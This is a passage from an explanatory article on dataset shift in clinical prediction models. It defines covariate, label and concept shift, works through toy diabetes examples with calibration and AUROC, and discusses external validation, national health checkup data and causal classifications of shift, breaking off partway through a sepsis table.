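# Dataset shift in clinical prediction models across hospitals and regions

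## What does a clinical prediction model assume about its patients?

A clinical prediction model is a formula or algorithm that uses facts about a patient, such as age, blood pressure and test results, to estimate the probability that the patient has a disease or will later have some event. QRISK3 estimates a person's risk of heart disease or stroke over the next ten years, and doctors use it to decide who should get preventive treatment. EuroSCORE estimates the risk of dying after heart surgery and also serves as a benchmark for the quality of surgical services (Elayan, Sperrin and colleagues, 2025, *Correcting for case-mix shift when developing clinical prediction models*). *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 1)* (Collins, Dhiman and colleagues, 2024) cites counts of more than 400 models for diagnosing chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, more than 300 for cardiovascular disease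 and more than 600 for the course of covid-19. Very few are in routine use, partly because their developers often fail to test them properly on the kind of patients they are meant for.

Developers train a model on records from one place, the source site, and doctors may then use it in another, the target site. Patients at the target site may be older or have milder disease, the laboratory may use different instruments, and doctors may be quicker or slower to record a diagnosis. Such differences in the data are called dataset shift, and the main kinds are covariate shift, label shift and concept shift. Dataset shift can make a model's predicted risks wrong, but it doesn't always do so.

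### A fixed function and a joint distribution

X denotes the inputs and Y the outcome, which is 1 if the person has or gets the disease and 0 if not. The model is a function f that returns a risk, f(X). Dockès, Varoquaux and Poline (2021), in *Preventing dataset shift from breaking machine-learning biomarkers*, describe how training produces f. The developers choose a family of candidate functions and apply them to patients whose outcomes they already know. They measure the error of each prediction, for instance by the squared difference (Y − f(X))², and keep the candidate with the smallest average error. After training, f stays the same, so two people with identical inputs get the same predicted risk at any hospital.

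A toy example makes this concrete. Suppose a diabetes model has one input, HbA1c, a blood measure of average glucose over the past two or three months, and the clinic records it only as high or low. The model returns a 20% risk of diabetes if HbA1c is high and 2% if it is low. At site A, 30% of people have a high HbA1c. At site B, 10% do. The prevalence of diabetes to expect at each site is the average of the two risks, weighted by how many people fall in each group:

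- Site A: 0.30 × 20% + 0.70 × 2% = 7.4%
- Site B: 0.10 × 20% + 0.90 × 2% = 3.8%

In a group of 1,000 people that means 74 cases at A and 38 at B, from the same f.

Each site has its own joint distribution of inputs and outcomes, P(X,Y), which gives the frequency of every combination of the two. It splits into two factors:

P(X,Y) = P(X) × P(Y|X)

The first factor, P(X), is how common each set of inputs is. For a high HbA1c, P(X) is 0.30 at site A and 0.10 at site B. The second factor, P(Y|X), is the risk at given inputs, or the share of people with those inputs who have the outcome. A prediction model estimates this second factor from the source site's records.

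Both factors enter into the model's accuracy. With squared error as the yardstick, the average error to expect at a site is

Σₓ P(x) × Σᵧ P(y|x) × (y − f(x))²

where the sums run over all possible inputs x and both possible outcomes y. Only f moves with the model from one site to the next. P(x) and P(y|x) belong to the site, so an error rate measured at A describes f in combination with A's patients. It is sure to hold for new patients only if they come from the same joint distribution. For anyone else the error may rise or fall, or happen to stay where it was. Dockès and his co-authors call this the crucial assumption behind the whole approach: that the people who will use the model's predictions come from the same population as the training examples. A larger training set doesn't get around it. More records from the same source reproduce whatever is unusual about that source.

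### How researchers score a model

"Accuracy" covers several things, and moving a model to a new site can worsen one without affecting another. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, illustrate the measures with one real model, ADNEX, which estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant. Its developers trained it on 5,909 patients. The test data came from 894 other women, 434 of whom had a malignant tumour.

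Discrimination is the model's ability to rank people by risk. The usual measure is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), or c statistic, which is the chance that the model ranks a random person who gets the outcome above a random person who does not. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. ADNEX scored 0.91, so it gave the woman with cancer the higher risk in about 91 of every 100 pairs of one woman with cancer and one without. Only the order counts, so dividing every ADNEX probability by 100 would leave the AUROC at 0.91, even though no woman would then appear to need major surgery. According to Riley, Archer and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 2)*, the AUROC also depends on the case mix, which is how age, severity, other illnesses and similar traits vary among the patients. It can therefore differ between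 two hospitals without any fault in the model.

Calibration is the agreement between predicted risks and observed outcome rates. If a model is well calibrated, about 40 in every 100 patients given a risk of 0.4 will have the outcome. The simplest check compares the predicted and observed totals. ADNEX's probabilities for the 894 women added up to about 353 cancers, but doctors found 434, which is 1.23 times as many. The model put the women's risks too low on average, even though it ranked them very well.

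Doctors often have to make a yes-or-no decision based on a predicted risk, so they need a decision threshold, the risk at or above which they act. A commonly recommended threshold for ADNEX is 10%, and a woman at or above it gets the more extensive operation for cancer. Choosing 10% means accepting up to nine unnecessary extensive operations for each one that a patient with cancer needed. The threshold is a judgment about harms and benefits, and clinicians from different countries consider anywhere from 5% to 40% reasonable for ADNEX.

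At the 10% threshold the 894 women divide as follows.

| | Malignant tumour | Benign tumour |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted risk 10% or more | 414 | 164 |
| Predicted risk under 10% | 20 | 296 |

Sensitivity is the share of people with the outcome whom the model flags, here 414 of 434 (95%). Specificity is the share of people without the outcome whom it leaves unflagged, here 296 of 460 (64%). Positive predictive value is the share of flagged people who have the outcome, here 414 of 578 (72%). Van Calster and his co-authors consider positive predictive value more useful at the bedside than sensitivity or specificity, because a doctor with a new patient knows the model's prediction but not yet the outcome.

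### Internal and external validation

A model nearly always looks good on the data used to train it. To show how good, Collins and his co-authors repeatedly drew samples from the records of 20,207 trauma patients and built models on them to predict death within 28 days. They gave each model four real predictors and ten that were pure noise. A model built on all the records had an AUROC of 0.815. In small samples, the AUROC measured on the training patients ranged from 0.7 to just under 1 and was on average much too high, because the models were overfitted, meaning they fit chance patterns in the sample.

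Internal validation guards against that by testing the model on the same population but, as far as possible, on different people. In k-fold cross-validation, for example, researchers split the records into k groups (usually five or ten), train on all but one, test on the group left out, and repeat until they have tested on every group. This gives a fair estimate of performance for new patients at the source site, but it cannot reveal dataset shift, because a random slice of site A's records has the same joint distribution as the rest. About 30% of people have high HbA1c in both the training and test parts.

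External validation tests a model by applying it, without refitting, to data from elsewhere or from a later period. Riley and colleagues give an example from a large international trial of heart attack treatments. They took a model for death within 30 days, built on 2,188 patients from the western United States, and applied it to the trial's other 38,642 patients. The AUROC was 0.81, and observed deaths exceeded predicted deaths by only about 1%. However, the model overestimated risk for patients whose predicted risk was above 20%. This may not matter much, since a patient at 30% and a patient at 50% would probably get the same care, and predictions were good between 5% and 10%, where they are more likely to affect decisions. The cause of the overestimation is also hard to identify. Overfitting typically produces predicted risks that are too extreme, and the training data included only 135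 deaths, so the small sample may have contributed as much as the change of place.

Researchers who have records from many places can test how a model performs in a new place before anyone uses it there. One study did this with a UK model for predicting deterioration in covid-19 patients, using data on 74,944 people in nine regions. It trained the model on eight regions and tested it on the ninth, repeating the process until each region had been held out once. The AUROC stayed between 0.75 and 0.77, which suggests that the model ranks patients by risk about equally well across those nine regions. The AUROC does not measure calibration, and the results do not show how the model would perform in other countries.

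One good external result doesn't show that a model will work everywhere. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (2023) describes such a study as a snapshot of one location, one period and one patient population. The training data and the independent test data can also share a flaw. If very ill patients rarely join studies, as Dockès and his co-authors observe, they will be missing from both, and a model that passes the test might still fail on a ward. A model can also work well in one part of a health system and badly in another. The Wells score, which estimates the probability of a deep vein thrombosis (a blood clot, usually in the leg), was developed using data from outpatients in secondary care. *External validation of clinical prediction models using big datasets from e-health records* (2016) reports that it does not adequately rule out clots in general practitioners'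 patients.

### Health checkups in Japan and South Korea

Hospitals supply much of the data for prediction models. Another large source is routine health checkups, which people have whether or not they feel ill. A checkup is a standard set of tests that usually includes a blood pressure reading and blood and urine tests. Japan and South Korea run checkups nationwide, which gives researchers millions of records of mostly similar tests from every part of each country.

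Japan added blood tests to its long-standing checkups for workers in 1989, according to *Positive Impact of Health Check-Ups and Guidance in the General Population* (2025). Since 2008, it has also had "specific health checkups" for people aged 40 to 74, which look for metabolic syndrome and its associated risks (high blood sugar, high blood pressure and abnormal blood fats). Insurers must offer one every year, but people face no penalty for not attending. In fiscal 2024, 31.6 million of 51.4 million eligible people (61.5%) attended, according to the Ministry of Health, Labour and Welfare's official count, *2024年度特定健康診査・特定保健指導の実施状況について*. The checkups measure HbA1c, and insurers count a value of 5.6% or more as a risk factor when deciding whom to offer health guidance.

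The people who attend checkups are not a random sample of those eligible. Municipal insurance covers the self-employed, the unemployed and part-time workers, and 38.8% of its eligible members attended. At the health insurance societies that companies run, 83.8% did, probably in large part because full-time employees have to take a yearly checkup. Among men aged 40 to 44, attendance was 19.8% under municipal insurance and 94.0% under the company societies. A model that is trained on one town's municipal records therefore uses data from about a fifth of the municipally insured men of that age, and they may well be the more health-conscious fifth. Company records from the same town would cover nearly all of a different group of men.

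Treatment makes the records even harder to interpret. In fiscal 2024, 31.1% of the people examined were taking medicine for high blood pressure, diabetes or abnormal blood fats. A normal blood pressure reading can come from a healthy person or from someone whose blood pressure is controlled by medicine, and the two may not have the same risk of stroke.

South Korea's screening programme began in 1980 and screens adults aged 20 and over, normally every two years. *Impact of COVID-19 on national health screening participation and chronic disease detection* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) lists its tests as a medical examination, blood pressure, fasting blood glucose and a lipid profile. In 2019, before the pandemic cut attendance, 11.6 million people aged 40 and over took part, 75.4% of those eligible. The listed tests do not include HbA1c, so a model that needs it, like the one in the toy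 example, could not run on these records without a substitute.

Korean checkup data are unusually easy to get. For each year, the government's open-data portal, data.go.kr, offers a random sample of one million people who had a checkup, with their measurements, sex, age band and a code for the province or large city. The code lets researchers treat one region as the source site and another as the target. In Japan, researchers have already tried transferring checkup models between Hirosaki, in the north of the main island, and Wakayama, several hundred kilometres to the south-west.

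## What kinds of dataset shift are there?

The people who come for checkups in Hirosaki and Wakayama may differ in age, in how many have diabetes, or in the risk that goes with a given test result. The standard classification of dataset shift sorts such differences by which part of the joint distribution P(X,Y) changes. Researchers developed it between 2000 and 2012 and still disagree about one of its central definitions. A newer classification sorts shifts by their cause, because two shifts can look identical in the data but need different remedies.

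### Four pure types

The joint distribution, which splits into P(X) × P(Y|X), also splits the other way round:

P(X,Y) = P(Y) × P(X|Y)

Here P(Y) is the prevalence of the outcome, and P(X|Y) is how common each set of inputs is among people with the outcome and among people without it. In either version one factor can change while the other stays the same, which gives four pure types of shift.

In covariate shift, the distribution of the inputs (covariates), P(X), differs between the sites, but P(Y|X) does not. *A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare* (Butler, Riley and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model trained on younger patients and then used on older ones. This is covariate shift as long as a 70-year-old with given test results has the same risk at both sites.

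In concept shift, the probability of the outcome given the inputs, P(Y|X), differs between settings. In the pure form, the distribution of the inputs, P(X), stays the same. Differences in treatment can cause concept shift. *Probabilistic Machine Learning for Healthcare* (Chen, Joshi and colleagues, 2021) describes a model of pneumonia risk that rated patients with asthma as lower-risk, contrary to the clinical literature. Doctors had treated those patients more intensively, and the model did not account for this. At a hospital that gave them only ordinary care, the same inputs would carry a higher risk.

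In label shift, which many machine-learning researchers call prior probability shift, P(Y) differs but P(X|Y) does not. "Label" is the machine-learning term for the recorded outcome. For example, a disease may be twice as common among one hospital's patients as among another's but cause the same symptoms in both.

In the remaining type, which Butler and colleagues call anti-causal features shift, P(X|Y) differs while the prevalence stays the same. It can arise when two hospitals see a disease equally often but use different scanners, so their images differ.

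The toy diabetes model, whose predicted risks of 20% and 2% are correct at site A, can illustrate all four kinds of shift. Sites A and B are the same as before, and sites C, D and E are new.

| Site | Share with high HbA1c | Share with diabetes | Risk if HbA1c is high | Risk if HbA1c is low | High HbA1c among people with diabetes | High HbA1c among people without |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (source) | 30% | 7.4% | 20% | 2.0% | 81% | 26% |
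| B (covariate shift) | 10% | 3.8% | 20% | 2.0% | 53% | 8% |
| C (label shift) | 34% | 14.8% | 35% | 4.2% | 81% | 26% |
| D (concept shift) | 30% | 10.4% | 30% | 2.0% | 87% | 23% |
| E (different instrument) | 53% | 7.4% | 13% | 1.6% | 90% | 50% |

The model's predicted risks are correct at only one of the four target sites, B. Diabetes is about half as common there as at A, so a difference in prevalence between two hospitals doesn't prove label shift.

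At C, people with diabetes are just as likely to have a high HbA1c as at A, and so are people without it. But diabetes is twice as common, and the risk at a high HbA1c is 35% instead of 20%. Bayes' rule gives the reason:

P(Y|X) = P(X|Y) × P(Y) / P(X)

If P(Y) changes and P(X|Y) does not, the risk at given inputs generally changes too. Label shift therefore makes the model's predictions wrong, but the odds change by the same factor for all patients. At any HbA1c level, the odds of diabetes at C are about 2.2 times those at A. At D and E, no single factor converts the old odds to the new ones.

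### How the names settled

The term covariate shift goes back to Shimodaira (2000), *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function*. The paper's examples are sample surveys and designed experiments, where the observed inputs are distributed differently from those in the whole population. Shimodaira treated this difference as a separate problem and proposed an early form of importance weighting to correct for it.

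*Dataset Shift in Machine Learning* (Quiñonero-Candela, Sugiyama and colleagues, 2009) gave the wider problem its name. It defines dataset shift as a difference in the joint distribution of X and Y between training and use, and treats covariate shift, in which P(Y|X) stays the same, as a special case.

The opening chapter, by Amos Storkey, lists six kinds of shift and gives a causal diagram for each. Besides covariate shift and prior probability shift, it includes sample selection bias, in which some people are less likely to enter the training data for reasons connected with the outcome, and imbalanced data, in which developers deliberately discard some of the more common cases. Domain shift is a change in measurement, such as a new unit or instrument. In source component shift, which Storkey thinks may be the most common kind, the data come from several sub-populations whose proportions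 change.

The diagrams matter because a model can predict well for years even if it has the direction of causation backwards. A formula that predicts a disease from its symptoms works while nothing changes, but it becomes less accurate if the disease becomes more common, even though the disease produces its symptoms exactly as before. Storkey warns that good performance without dataset shift is no evidence of good performance with it.

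By 2012, researchers were using the terms for dataset shift inconsistently. In *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification*, Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues (2012) found six other names for dataset shift in the literature, including "changing environments" and "fracture points". They also collected definitions of covariate shift from seven earlier works. Several works required P(Y|X) to stay the same, one required it to change, and another gave two conflicting definitions.

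Their solution was to classify problems by whether the inputs cause the outcome or the outcome causes the inputs. A cardholder's behaviour determines whether there is fraud, for example, while a disease produces its symptoms, so they put most medical diagnosis in the second group. By their definition, covariate shift occurs only when the inputs are the causes, and prior probability shift only when the outcome is the cause. Concept shift can occur in both settings, and means that the distribution of the cause stays the same but its relation to the effect changes. A new scanner that makes the same tumours look different would count as concept shift in a diagnostic model, although Butler and colleagues use a separate name for it.

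Moreno-Torres and colleagues also reclassified sample selection bias as a cause of dataset shift rather than a type, because it can produce several types. If a person's chance of entering the training data depends only on the inputs, selection can cause covariate shift. If it depends only on the outcome, selection can cause prior probability shift, and if it depends on both, any type is possible.

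Dockès and colleagues give a simulated example of a model that estimates a tumour's volume, Y, from a CT scan. The image value, X, is the tumour's volume plus the dose of contrast agent (a substance that makes tissue show up on the scan) plus noise. If researchers discard scans because of the image itself, for instance because it is too noisy, the relation between image and tumour volume stays the same, so this is covariate shift. Suppose instead that patients who received a low dose are less likely to enter the training data. A given image value then goes with a smaller tumour in the training data than among patients in general, because more of the value comes from the contrast agent. P(Y|X) has therefore changed, even though nobody selected patients by tumour size.

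### Why most sites differ in several ways at once

Moreno-Torres and colleagues mention the case in which both factors of the joint distribution change, but only for completeness. They considered it rarer than the pure types and so hard that it was "impossible to solve". Later authors who write about medicine disagree that it is rare. Wan, Caffo and Vedula (2022), in *A Unified Framework on Generalizability of Clinical Prediction Models*, conjecture that the different ways a shift can arise occur together more often than not, and Butler and colleagues state that mixtures are the usual case in healthcare. Neither group counted how often mixtures occur, but there are good reasons to believe them.

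Models never include everything that affects the outcome, and the factors they leave out can differ between sites. Suppose that, among people with a high HbA1c, the risk of diabetes is 30% for those who are overweight and 10% for the rest at every site, but the records don't include weight. If half of the people with a high HbA1c at the source site are overweight, the group's average risk is 20%. If only a fifth are overweight at the target site, it is 14%. The target site will probably also have fewer people with a high HbA1c, because excess weight raises blood glucose. So P(X), P(Y) and P(Y|X) all change, even though the biology is the same at both sites. Butler and colleagues call this a confounder shift.

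Even a textbook example of a pure shift can be mixed. Storkey illustrates covariate shift with a model that predicts lung cancer within five years from a person's smoking habits. A public smoking ban changes how much people smoke, but it shouldn't affect the risk of someone whose own habits stay the same. Storkey sets aside passive smoking in a footnote, but a ban would also reduce the smoke that non-smokers breathe in and lower their risk, which changes P(Y|X).

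The Wells score is another example. Wan and colleagues present its weaker results in general practice as a case of prior probability (label) shift, since patients in secondary care are a select group who are more likely to have a clot. But they also report that both sensitivity and specificity were lower in general practice. Pure label shift would leave both unchanged, because sensitivity depends only on the inputs of people who have the outcome, and specificity only on the inputs of people who don't. In the table, for example, a rule that flags everyone with a high HbA1c has a sensitivity of 81% and a specificity of 74% at both sites A and C. The Wells score's lower sensitivity and specificity therefore suggest that P(X|Y) differed too, perhaps because general practitioners tend to see patients earlier in the course of a disease.

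### Must the risk at given inputs stay the same?

Wan and colleagues conclude from such cases that the usual definition of covariate shift is too narrow. They call any difference in P(X) covariate shift, whether or not P(Y|X) also changes. Their example comes from earlier work on sleep apnoea, a disorder in which breathing repeatedly stops during sleep. That work compared the general population with patients referred to sleep clinics. Even when researchers select people from the general population who match the clinic patients on every measured characteristic, prediction doesn't work equally well in both groups, because the data don't contain all the reasons why doctors refer someone to a sleep clinic. Wan and colleagues argue that when the inputs differ, their relation to the outcome may well differ too, so the definition should allow for both.

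The broader definition is easier to apply. A hospital can compare its patients' ages and test results with those at the source site on the first day, but it has to wait for outcomes to check P(Y|X). With this definition, it can also call a difference in inputs covariate shift without making the untested assumption that the risks are stable. Chen and colleagues, like Wan and colleagues, define covariate shift as a change in the distribution of the inputs.

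Under the broad definition, however, the name "covariate shift" no longer indicates whether a model's predictions are still right. Sites B, C and E would all have covariate shift, although the model is correct only at B. Site C would also have prior probability shift and concept shift. The mathematical results about covariate shift, including Shimodaira's, rely on a stable P(Y|X) and don't apply to the broader category.

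Wan and colleagues' diagram also conflicts with their definition. It has an arrow from the difference between sites to X and another from X to Y. They infer that Y is independent of the site once X is known, and that the relation between X and Y can therefore be transferred to the new site. But that independence means P(Y|X) is the same at both sites, which is the condition they had dropped. To represent the sleep clinic, the diagram would need an addition, such as an unmeasured reason for referral that affects both the inputs and the outcome.

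The narrow definition of covariate shift is more useful for deciding whether to move a model, provided that people check whether the relationship between predictors and outcome is stable. The sleep-clinic example is a good argument against assuming covariate shift, but it doesn't require a new meaning for the term, because it is a mixture of covariate shift and concept shift.

Other names are also used inconsistently, so the formula in a paper is a safer guide than the name. Chen and colleagues use "label shift" for a change in P(Y|X), which most authors call concept shift. Wan and colleagues write that earlier definitions of prior probability shift required a stable P(Y|X), but those definitions required a stable P(X|Y). Moreno-Torres and colleagues make the same mistake in their closing summary, contradicting their own formal definition. Under the mistaken definition, site B would count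 as prior probability shift, because its prevalence differs from site A's and its P(Y|X) doesn't, even though it is the standard case of covariate shift.

### Sorting shifts by their origin

Butler and colleagues propose a second classification to help find the causes of a shift. It has three categories, which can overlap, based on where in the health system the shift comes from.

Population-level shifts are differences in the patients themselves, such as their age, sex, ethnicity and deprivation, and in how common and severe diseases are. Butler and colleagues also include referral and access to care, because these determine who becomes a patient. For example, a model trained on hospital admissions may give poorly calibrated risk estimates in general practice, where people are usually less ill.

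Exposure, selection and observation-level shifts come from the way institutions admit, treat and record patients. A source site may calculate body mass index from measured height and weight, while the target site uses less accurate figures reported by patients. Two observers can also give the same patient different scores on the Glasgow coma scale, which rates consciousness. Selection shift can arise when people who look after their health are more likely to appear in a dataset, as may happen with Japan's municipal checkups.

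A classic example from cancer care is the Will Rogers phenomenon, in which better diagnostic tools move patients from one disease stage to another without any change in their health. Suppose a hospital has 100 patients with early cancer, of whom 80 survive, and 100 with late cancer, of whom 20 survive. A better scanner reveals that 20 of the early patients have small secondary tumours, so doctors reclassify them as late. Ten of them survive. Survival is now 70 out of 80 (88%) in the early group and 30 out of 120 (25%) in the late group. Both rates have gone up, but the total is still 100 survivors out of 200. If a model uses cancer stage as an input, there would be concept shift between a hospital with the old scanner and one with the new, even if their patients were identical.

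Definition-level shifts are changes in what the data mean. When experts replaced the Sepsis-2 criteria, which looked for signs of inflammation, with Sepsis-3, which looks for signs of failing organs, a different group of patients counted as having sepsis. Two hospitals that use different criteria can therefore record different values of Y for the same patient. Covid-19 had no code of its own in the International Classification of Diseases until April 2020, so hospitals recorded earlier cases as pneumonia or acute respiratory distress syndrome.

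### One pattern, several causes

Butler and colleagues use causal graphs to connect the origins of a shift with its effects. Each variable is a circle. An arrow from A to B means that forcing A to take a different value, with everything else held constant, would change how likely each value of B is. Squares, called shift variables, represent the site, the period or the policy in force. An arrow from a square to a circle means that the distribution of the circle's variable can differ between settings.

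Their introductory graph has arrows from smoking to lung cancer and from lung cancer to weight loss, since each raises the risk of the next. Age, occupational hazards and social circumstances complicate the link between smoking and cancer. Suppose a health service screens people aged 55 to 74 who have ever smoked, and then extends screening to other ages and to people who have never smoked. Doctors will find some cancers earlier, before the patients have lost much weight. The graph shows the screening policy as a square with a single arrow to weight loss. Weight loss is now an unreliable input for a model that uses it to detect lung cancer, and the model's developers could have seen this from the graph before the policy changed.

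A graph can also distinguish causes that look the same in the data. Butler and colleagues describe a hypothetical sepsis model that performs very well at the hospital that developed it and poorly at another. Investigators find that the inputs have different distributions at the two hospitals, but standard corrections such as importance weighting barely improve performance. They later notice that the hospitals use different monitoring equipment, which produces different readings for the same patient, so the right remedy is to calibrate the measurements.

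A hypothetical example shows why weighting fails here. Suppose heart rate is the only input, and at the source hospital the risk of sepsis is 10% at 100 beats per minute and 20% at 110. The target hospital's monitors read 10 beats per minute too high, so a patient with a true heart rate of 100 is recorded at 110, and the model predicts a 20% risk when the true risk is 10%.

Suppose instead that both hospitals' monitors are accurate, but the target hospital's patients are sicker and their heart rates really are 10 beats per minute higher. Their readings would have the same distribution as with the faulty monitors, but this is covariate shift, and the model is right at every reading.

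Importance weighting gives more influence to source patients who resemble the target's patients, so in both situations it favours source patients with high readings. This doesn't help if the target hospital's monitors read 10 beats per minute too high. Source patients with a reading of 110 had a true heart rate of 110 and a 20% risk, so the reweighted model still returns 20%. Subtracting 10 from every reading at the target hospital would fix the error, but it would make a correct model wrong if the patients are sicker. Attaching both kinds of monitor to a few patients would show which situation applies, without waiting for anyone to develop sepsis.

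P(Y|X) can also change for reasons unrelated to equipment. In another of Butler and colleagues' cases, a model predicts whether a patient will have severe dementia in two years. One input is whether the patient takes donepezil, a drug for the symptoms of Alzheimer's disease. The source clinic prescribes it only when symptoms are advanced, so the model learns to associate a prescription with a high risk of severe dementia. The target clinic prescribes it at the first signs, so the model greatly overestimates risk there. Butler and colleagues would leave the drug out and rely on a blood marker, p-tau217, which they expect to behave the same way at both clinics. If data from the target clinic were available in advance, they could keep the drug and adjust for the difference in prescribing.

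Admission rules can have a similar effect. Suppose that, in a population of 1,000 people with heart failure, 100 have severe asthma, and that 20% of people have severe heart failure whether or not they have asthma. A specialised hospital admits everyone who has either severe condition, but only one in ten of the others. It admits all 100 people with asthma, of whom 20 have severe heart failure. Of the 900 people without asthma, it admits the 180 with severe heart failure and 72 of the other 720, or 252 in total. Among its patients, severe heart failure affects 20% of those with asthma and 71% of those without, so a model trained on their data would predict a lower risk of severe heart failure for people with asthma. At a community hospital that admits people more freely, that link weakens or disappears.

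Weighting works in this case, but with different weights from those investigators tried in the sepsis case. Each patient's weight is one divided by their chance of admission, so each of the 72 without severe heart failure counts ten times. The 252 patients without asthma then represent 900 people, 180 of whom have severe heart failure, and the rate returns to 20%. But the hospital needs data on people it did not admit to calculate these weights.

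These remedies depend on somebody knowing about the monitors, the prescribing habits or the admission rules. Butler and colleagues acknowledge that causal graphs of real systems are often wrong or incomplete, and that some differences between hospitals, such as professional norms and how staff organise their work, may not fit into a graph at all.

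## When does a shift in the inputs leave predictions sound?

A prediction model returns the same risk for the same recorded inputs at every site, so saying that a shift in the inputs "affects predictions" can mean several things, each of which can happen without the others. High predictions may become more or less common, the predictions may become less accurate, or doctors who act on them may make different decisions.

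### One model at three sites

The toy diabetes model predicts a 20% risk for people with a high HbA1c and 2% for everyone else. Suppose clinics offer a follow-up glucose test to anyone with a predicted risk of 10% or more. The table gives the results per 1,000 people at the source site, A, and at two target sites from the previous section, B and C. The true risks at B are the same as at A, but at C they are 35% and 4.2%.

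| | A (source) | B (covariate shift) | C (label shift) |
|---|---|---|---|
| People offered the test | 300 | 100 | 341 |
| Predicted cases of diabetes | 74 | 38 | 81 |
| Actual cases of diabetes | 74 | 38 | 148 |
| AUROC | 0.776 | 0.722 | 0.776 |
| Average squared error | 0.062 | 0.034 | 0.113 |
| Sensitivity | 81% | 53% | 81% |

Every predicted risk is correct at B, so the model is perfectly calibrated there. Its AUROC is lower than at A because B's case mix is harder to rank, not because the model is worse. The AUROC compares predictions in pairs of one person with diabetes and one without, and counts a tie as half a success. At A, the person with diabetes has the higher prediction in 60% of pairs, and the two predictions tie in 35%. At B, both figures are 48%. Ties are more common at B because 18 of its 38 people with diabetes have a low HbA1c, compared with 14 of the 74 at A.

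The average squared error, however, improves. It falls by almost half because most people at B have a 2% risk, and a prediction of 2% is usually close to the outcome. The shift from A to B is therefore harmful by AUROC but not by squared error, so whether a shift counts as harmful depends on the measure used.

At C, people with a high HbA1c still get a prediction of 20%, which is now wrong. The predictions add up to 81 cases, but there are 148. The AUROC is the same as at A, so someone who compared only AUROCs would think the model worked better at C than at B.

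Even so, the clinic at C makes the right decisions. A person with a high HbA1c has a true risk of 35%, rather than the predicted 20%, and should get the test at either risk. A person with a low HbA1c has a true risk of 4.2%, rather than the predicted 2%, and should not get it at either risk. If the threshold were 30%, the clinic would offer the test to nobody, even though people with a high HbA1c should get it.

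At B, the decisions match the true risks at any threshold, but the clinic does a third as many tests as A does and finds only 53% of the people with diabetes. Based on HbA1c alone, the others have a 2% risk, so finding them would take a lower threshold or another input.

### Why calibration can hold while the AUROC changes

The contrast between B and C follows from a general result. Van Amsterdam (2024) proves in *A causal viewpoint on prediction model performance under changes in case-mix* that covariate shift preserves perfect calibration, because calibration depends on P(Y|X), and that label shift preserves the AUROC, because discrimination depends on P(X|Y). For calibration, if the predicted risk equals the true risk at every set of inputs found at the source site, then under covariate shift the average gap between them is also zero at any target site, whatever its mix of patients, as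 long as all of their inputs also occur at the source.

The condition is stricter than ordinary calibration, because people who get the same prediction can have different true risks that average out to it. In an example from the previous section, the risk at a high HbA1c was 20% at the source site but 14% at the target site, where fewer people were overweight. If the records did include weight but the developers left it out of the model, this would be covariate shift, because the risk given HbA1c and weight together is the same at both sites. A model calibrated at the source site would still predict 20% at the target site, where the risk is 14%.

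Errors confined to one range of risk can also affect more patients when the inputs shift. The heart attack model from the western United States overestimated only the higher risks, and a hospital with sicker patients would have more people in that range.

Van Amsterdam also uses cause and effect to predict which performance measure will be stable. In prognosis, the inputs usually help to cause the outcome, so a different case mix changes P(X), and calibration should remain stable. In diagnosis, the disease causes the symptoms, so a different case mix changes P(Y), and the AUROC should remain stable. Van Amsterdam tested this on 1,170 external validations of 342 cardiovascular models. The variance of the change in AUROC, measured relative to the model's original margin over 0.5, was about eight times as high for prognostic models as for diagnostic ones.

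This fits the theory, but only 16 of the validations were of diagnostic models, and the data had no calibration figures, so the prediction about calibration remains untested. The division into prognosis and diagnosis is also rough, since many diagnostic models use predictors that are not symptoms, such as age. Still, a lower AUROC at a new hospital is not enough reason to refit a prognostic model.

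### Inputs that make no difference

Suppose the records at A and B also include height, which the diabetes model doesn't use. Half of the people at A are tall, compared with 90% at B. If height is unrelated to HbA1c and diabetes, this difference doesn't change the table. A statistical comparison of all the recorded inputs would still show a large shift.

A shift in an input that the model ignores can still make its predictions wrong. This happened with weight in the earlier example, because weight carries information about the risk of diabetes that HbA1c doesn't. Height, in this example, carries no such information.

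Lu and Ishwaran (2026), in *General OOD detection via model-aware and subspace-aware variable priority*, give a formal definition of the inputs that matter. A predictive subspace, S₀, is a set of inputs that satisfies

P(Y | X) = P(Y | X restricted to S₀)

at the source site. In other words, once the inputs in S₀ are known, the others add nothing to the prediction. If height is irrelevant and weight is not recorded, HbA1c alone is a predictive subspace. HbA1c and height together also qualify, because the definition doesn't ask for the smallest possible set. If the records include weight and it matters, HbA1c alone no longer qualifies, but HbA1c and weight together do.

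If P(Y|X) is the same at both sites, a shift confined to inputs outside S₀ leaves the correct risks unchanged. This condition needs separate evidence because S₀ describes only the source site, and an input that is irrelevant there could matter elsewhere. The true S₀ is also unknown for real data, so Lu and Ishwaran estimate it from a random forest (a large collection of decision trees) and use the estimate to detect unusual patients.

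### When covariate shift does no harm

Under covariate shift, a model's predicted risks stay correct if the model estimates P(Y|X) correctly for all inputs that occur at the target site. To learn those risks, its developers need enough source patients with similar inputs.

Sometimes the training data include no patients of a kind found at the target site. Dockès and colleagues give the example of a model that predicts heart failure and uses sex as an input, but was trained only on men. The data contain no information about how the risk differs in women, and no statistical adjustment can supply it. It is less of a problem when the source site has kinds of patients that the target site lacks.

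Having few training patients of a given kind is a milder version of the same problem. In a sample of 1,000 people from site A, 300 have a high HbA1c, and an estimate of their 20% risk has a standard error of 2.3 percentage points. A sample of 1,000 from site B has only 100 such people, and the standard error rises to 4 points. A model trained at B and used at A would therefore give its least precise estimates for a group that is three times as common at A. Training at A and using the model at B is safer, even though the difference between the sites is the same.

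The model must also be flexible enough to fit the true relation. The online tutorial *Covariate shift* demonstrates this with records of intensive-care patients, some of whom developed sepsis. Most of the 15,000 patients in the source group spent some time in hospital before moving to intensive care, while most of the 8,000 other patients in the target group went there almost immediately. A patient's chance of selection depends only on this delay, which is one of the inputs, so P(Y|X) is the same in both groups.

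The tutorial trains two models on part of the source group. One is a logistic regression, in which the predicted risk can only rise or only fall as the delay gets longer. The other uses gradient boosting, which combines many small decision trees and can fit more complicated patterns.

| | AUROC, source | AUROC, target | Predicted and observed sepsis, source | Predicted and observed sepsis, target |
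|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.59 | 0.50 | 4.0%, 4.0% | 3.0%, 5.0% |
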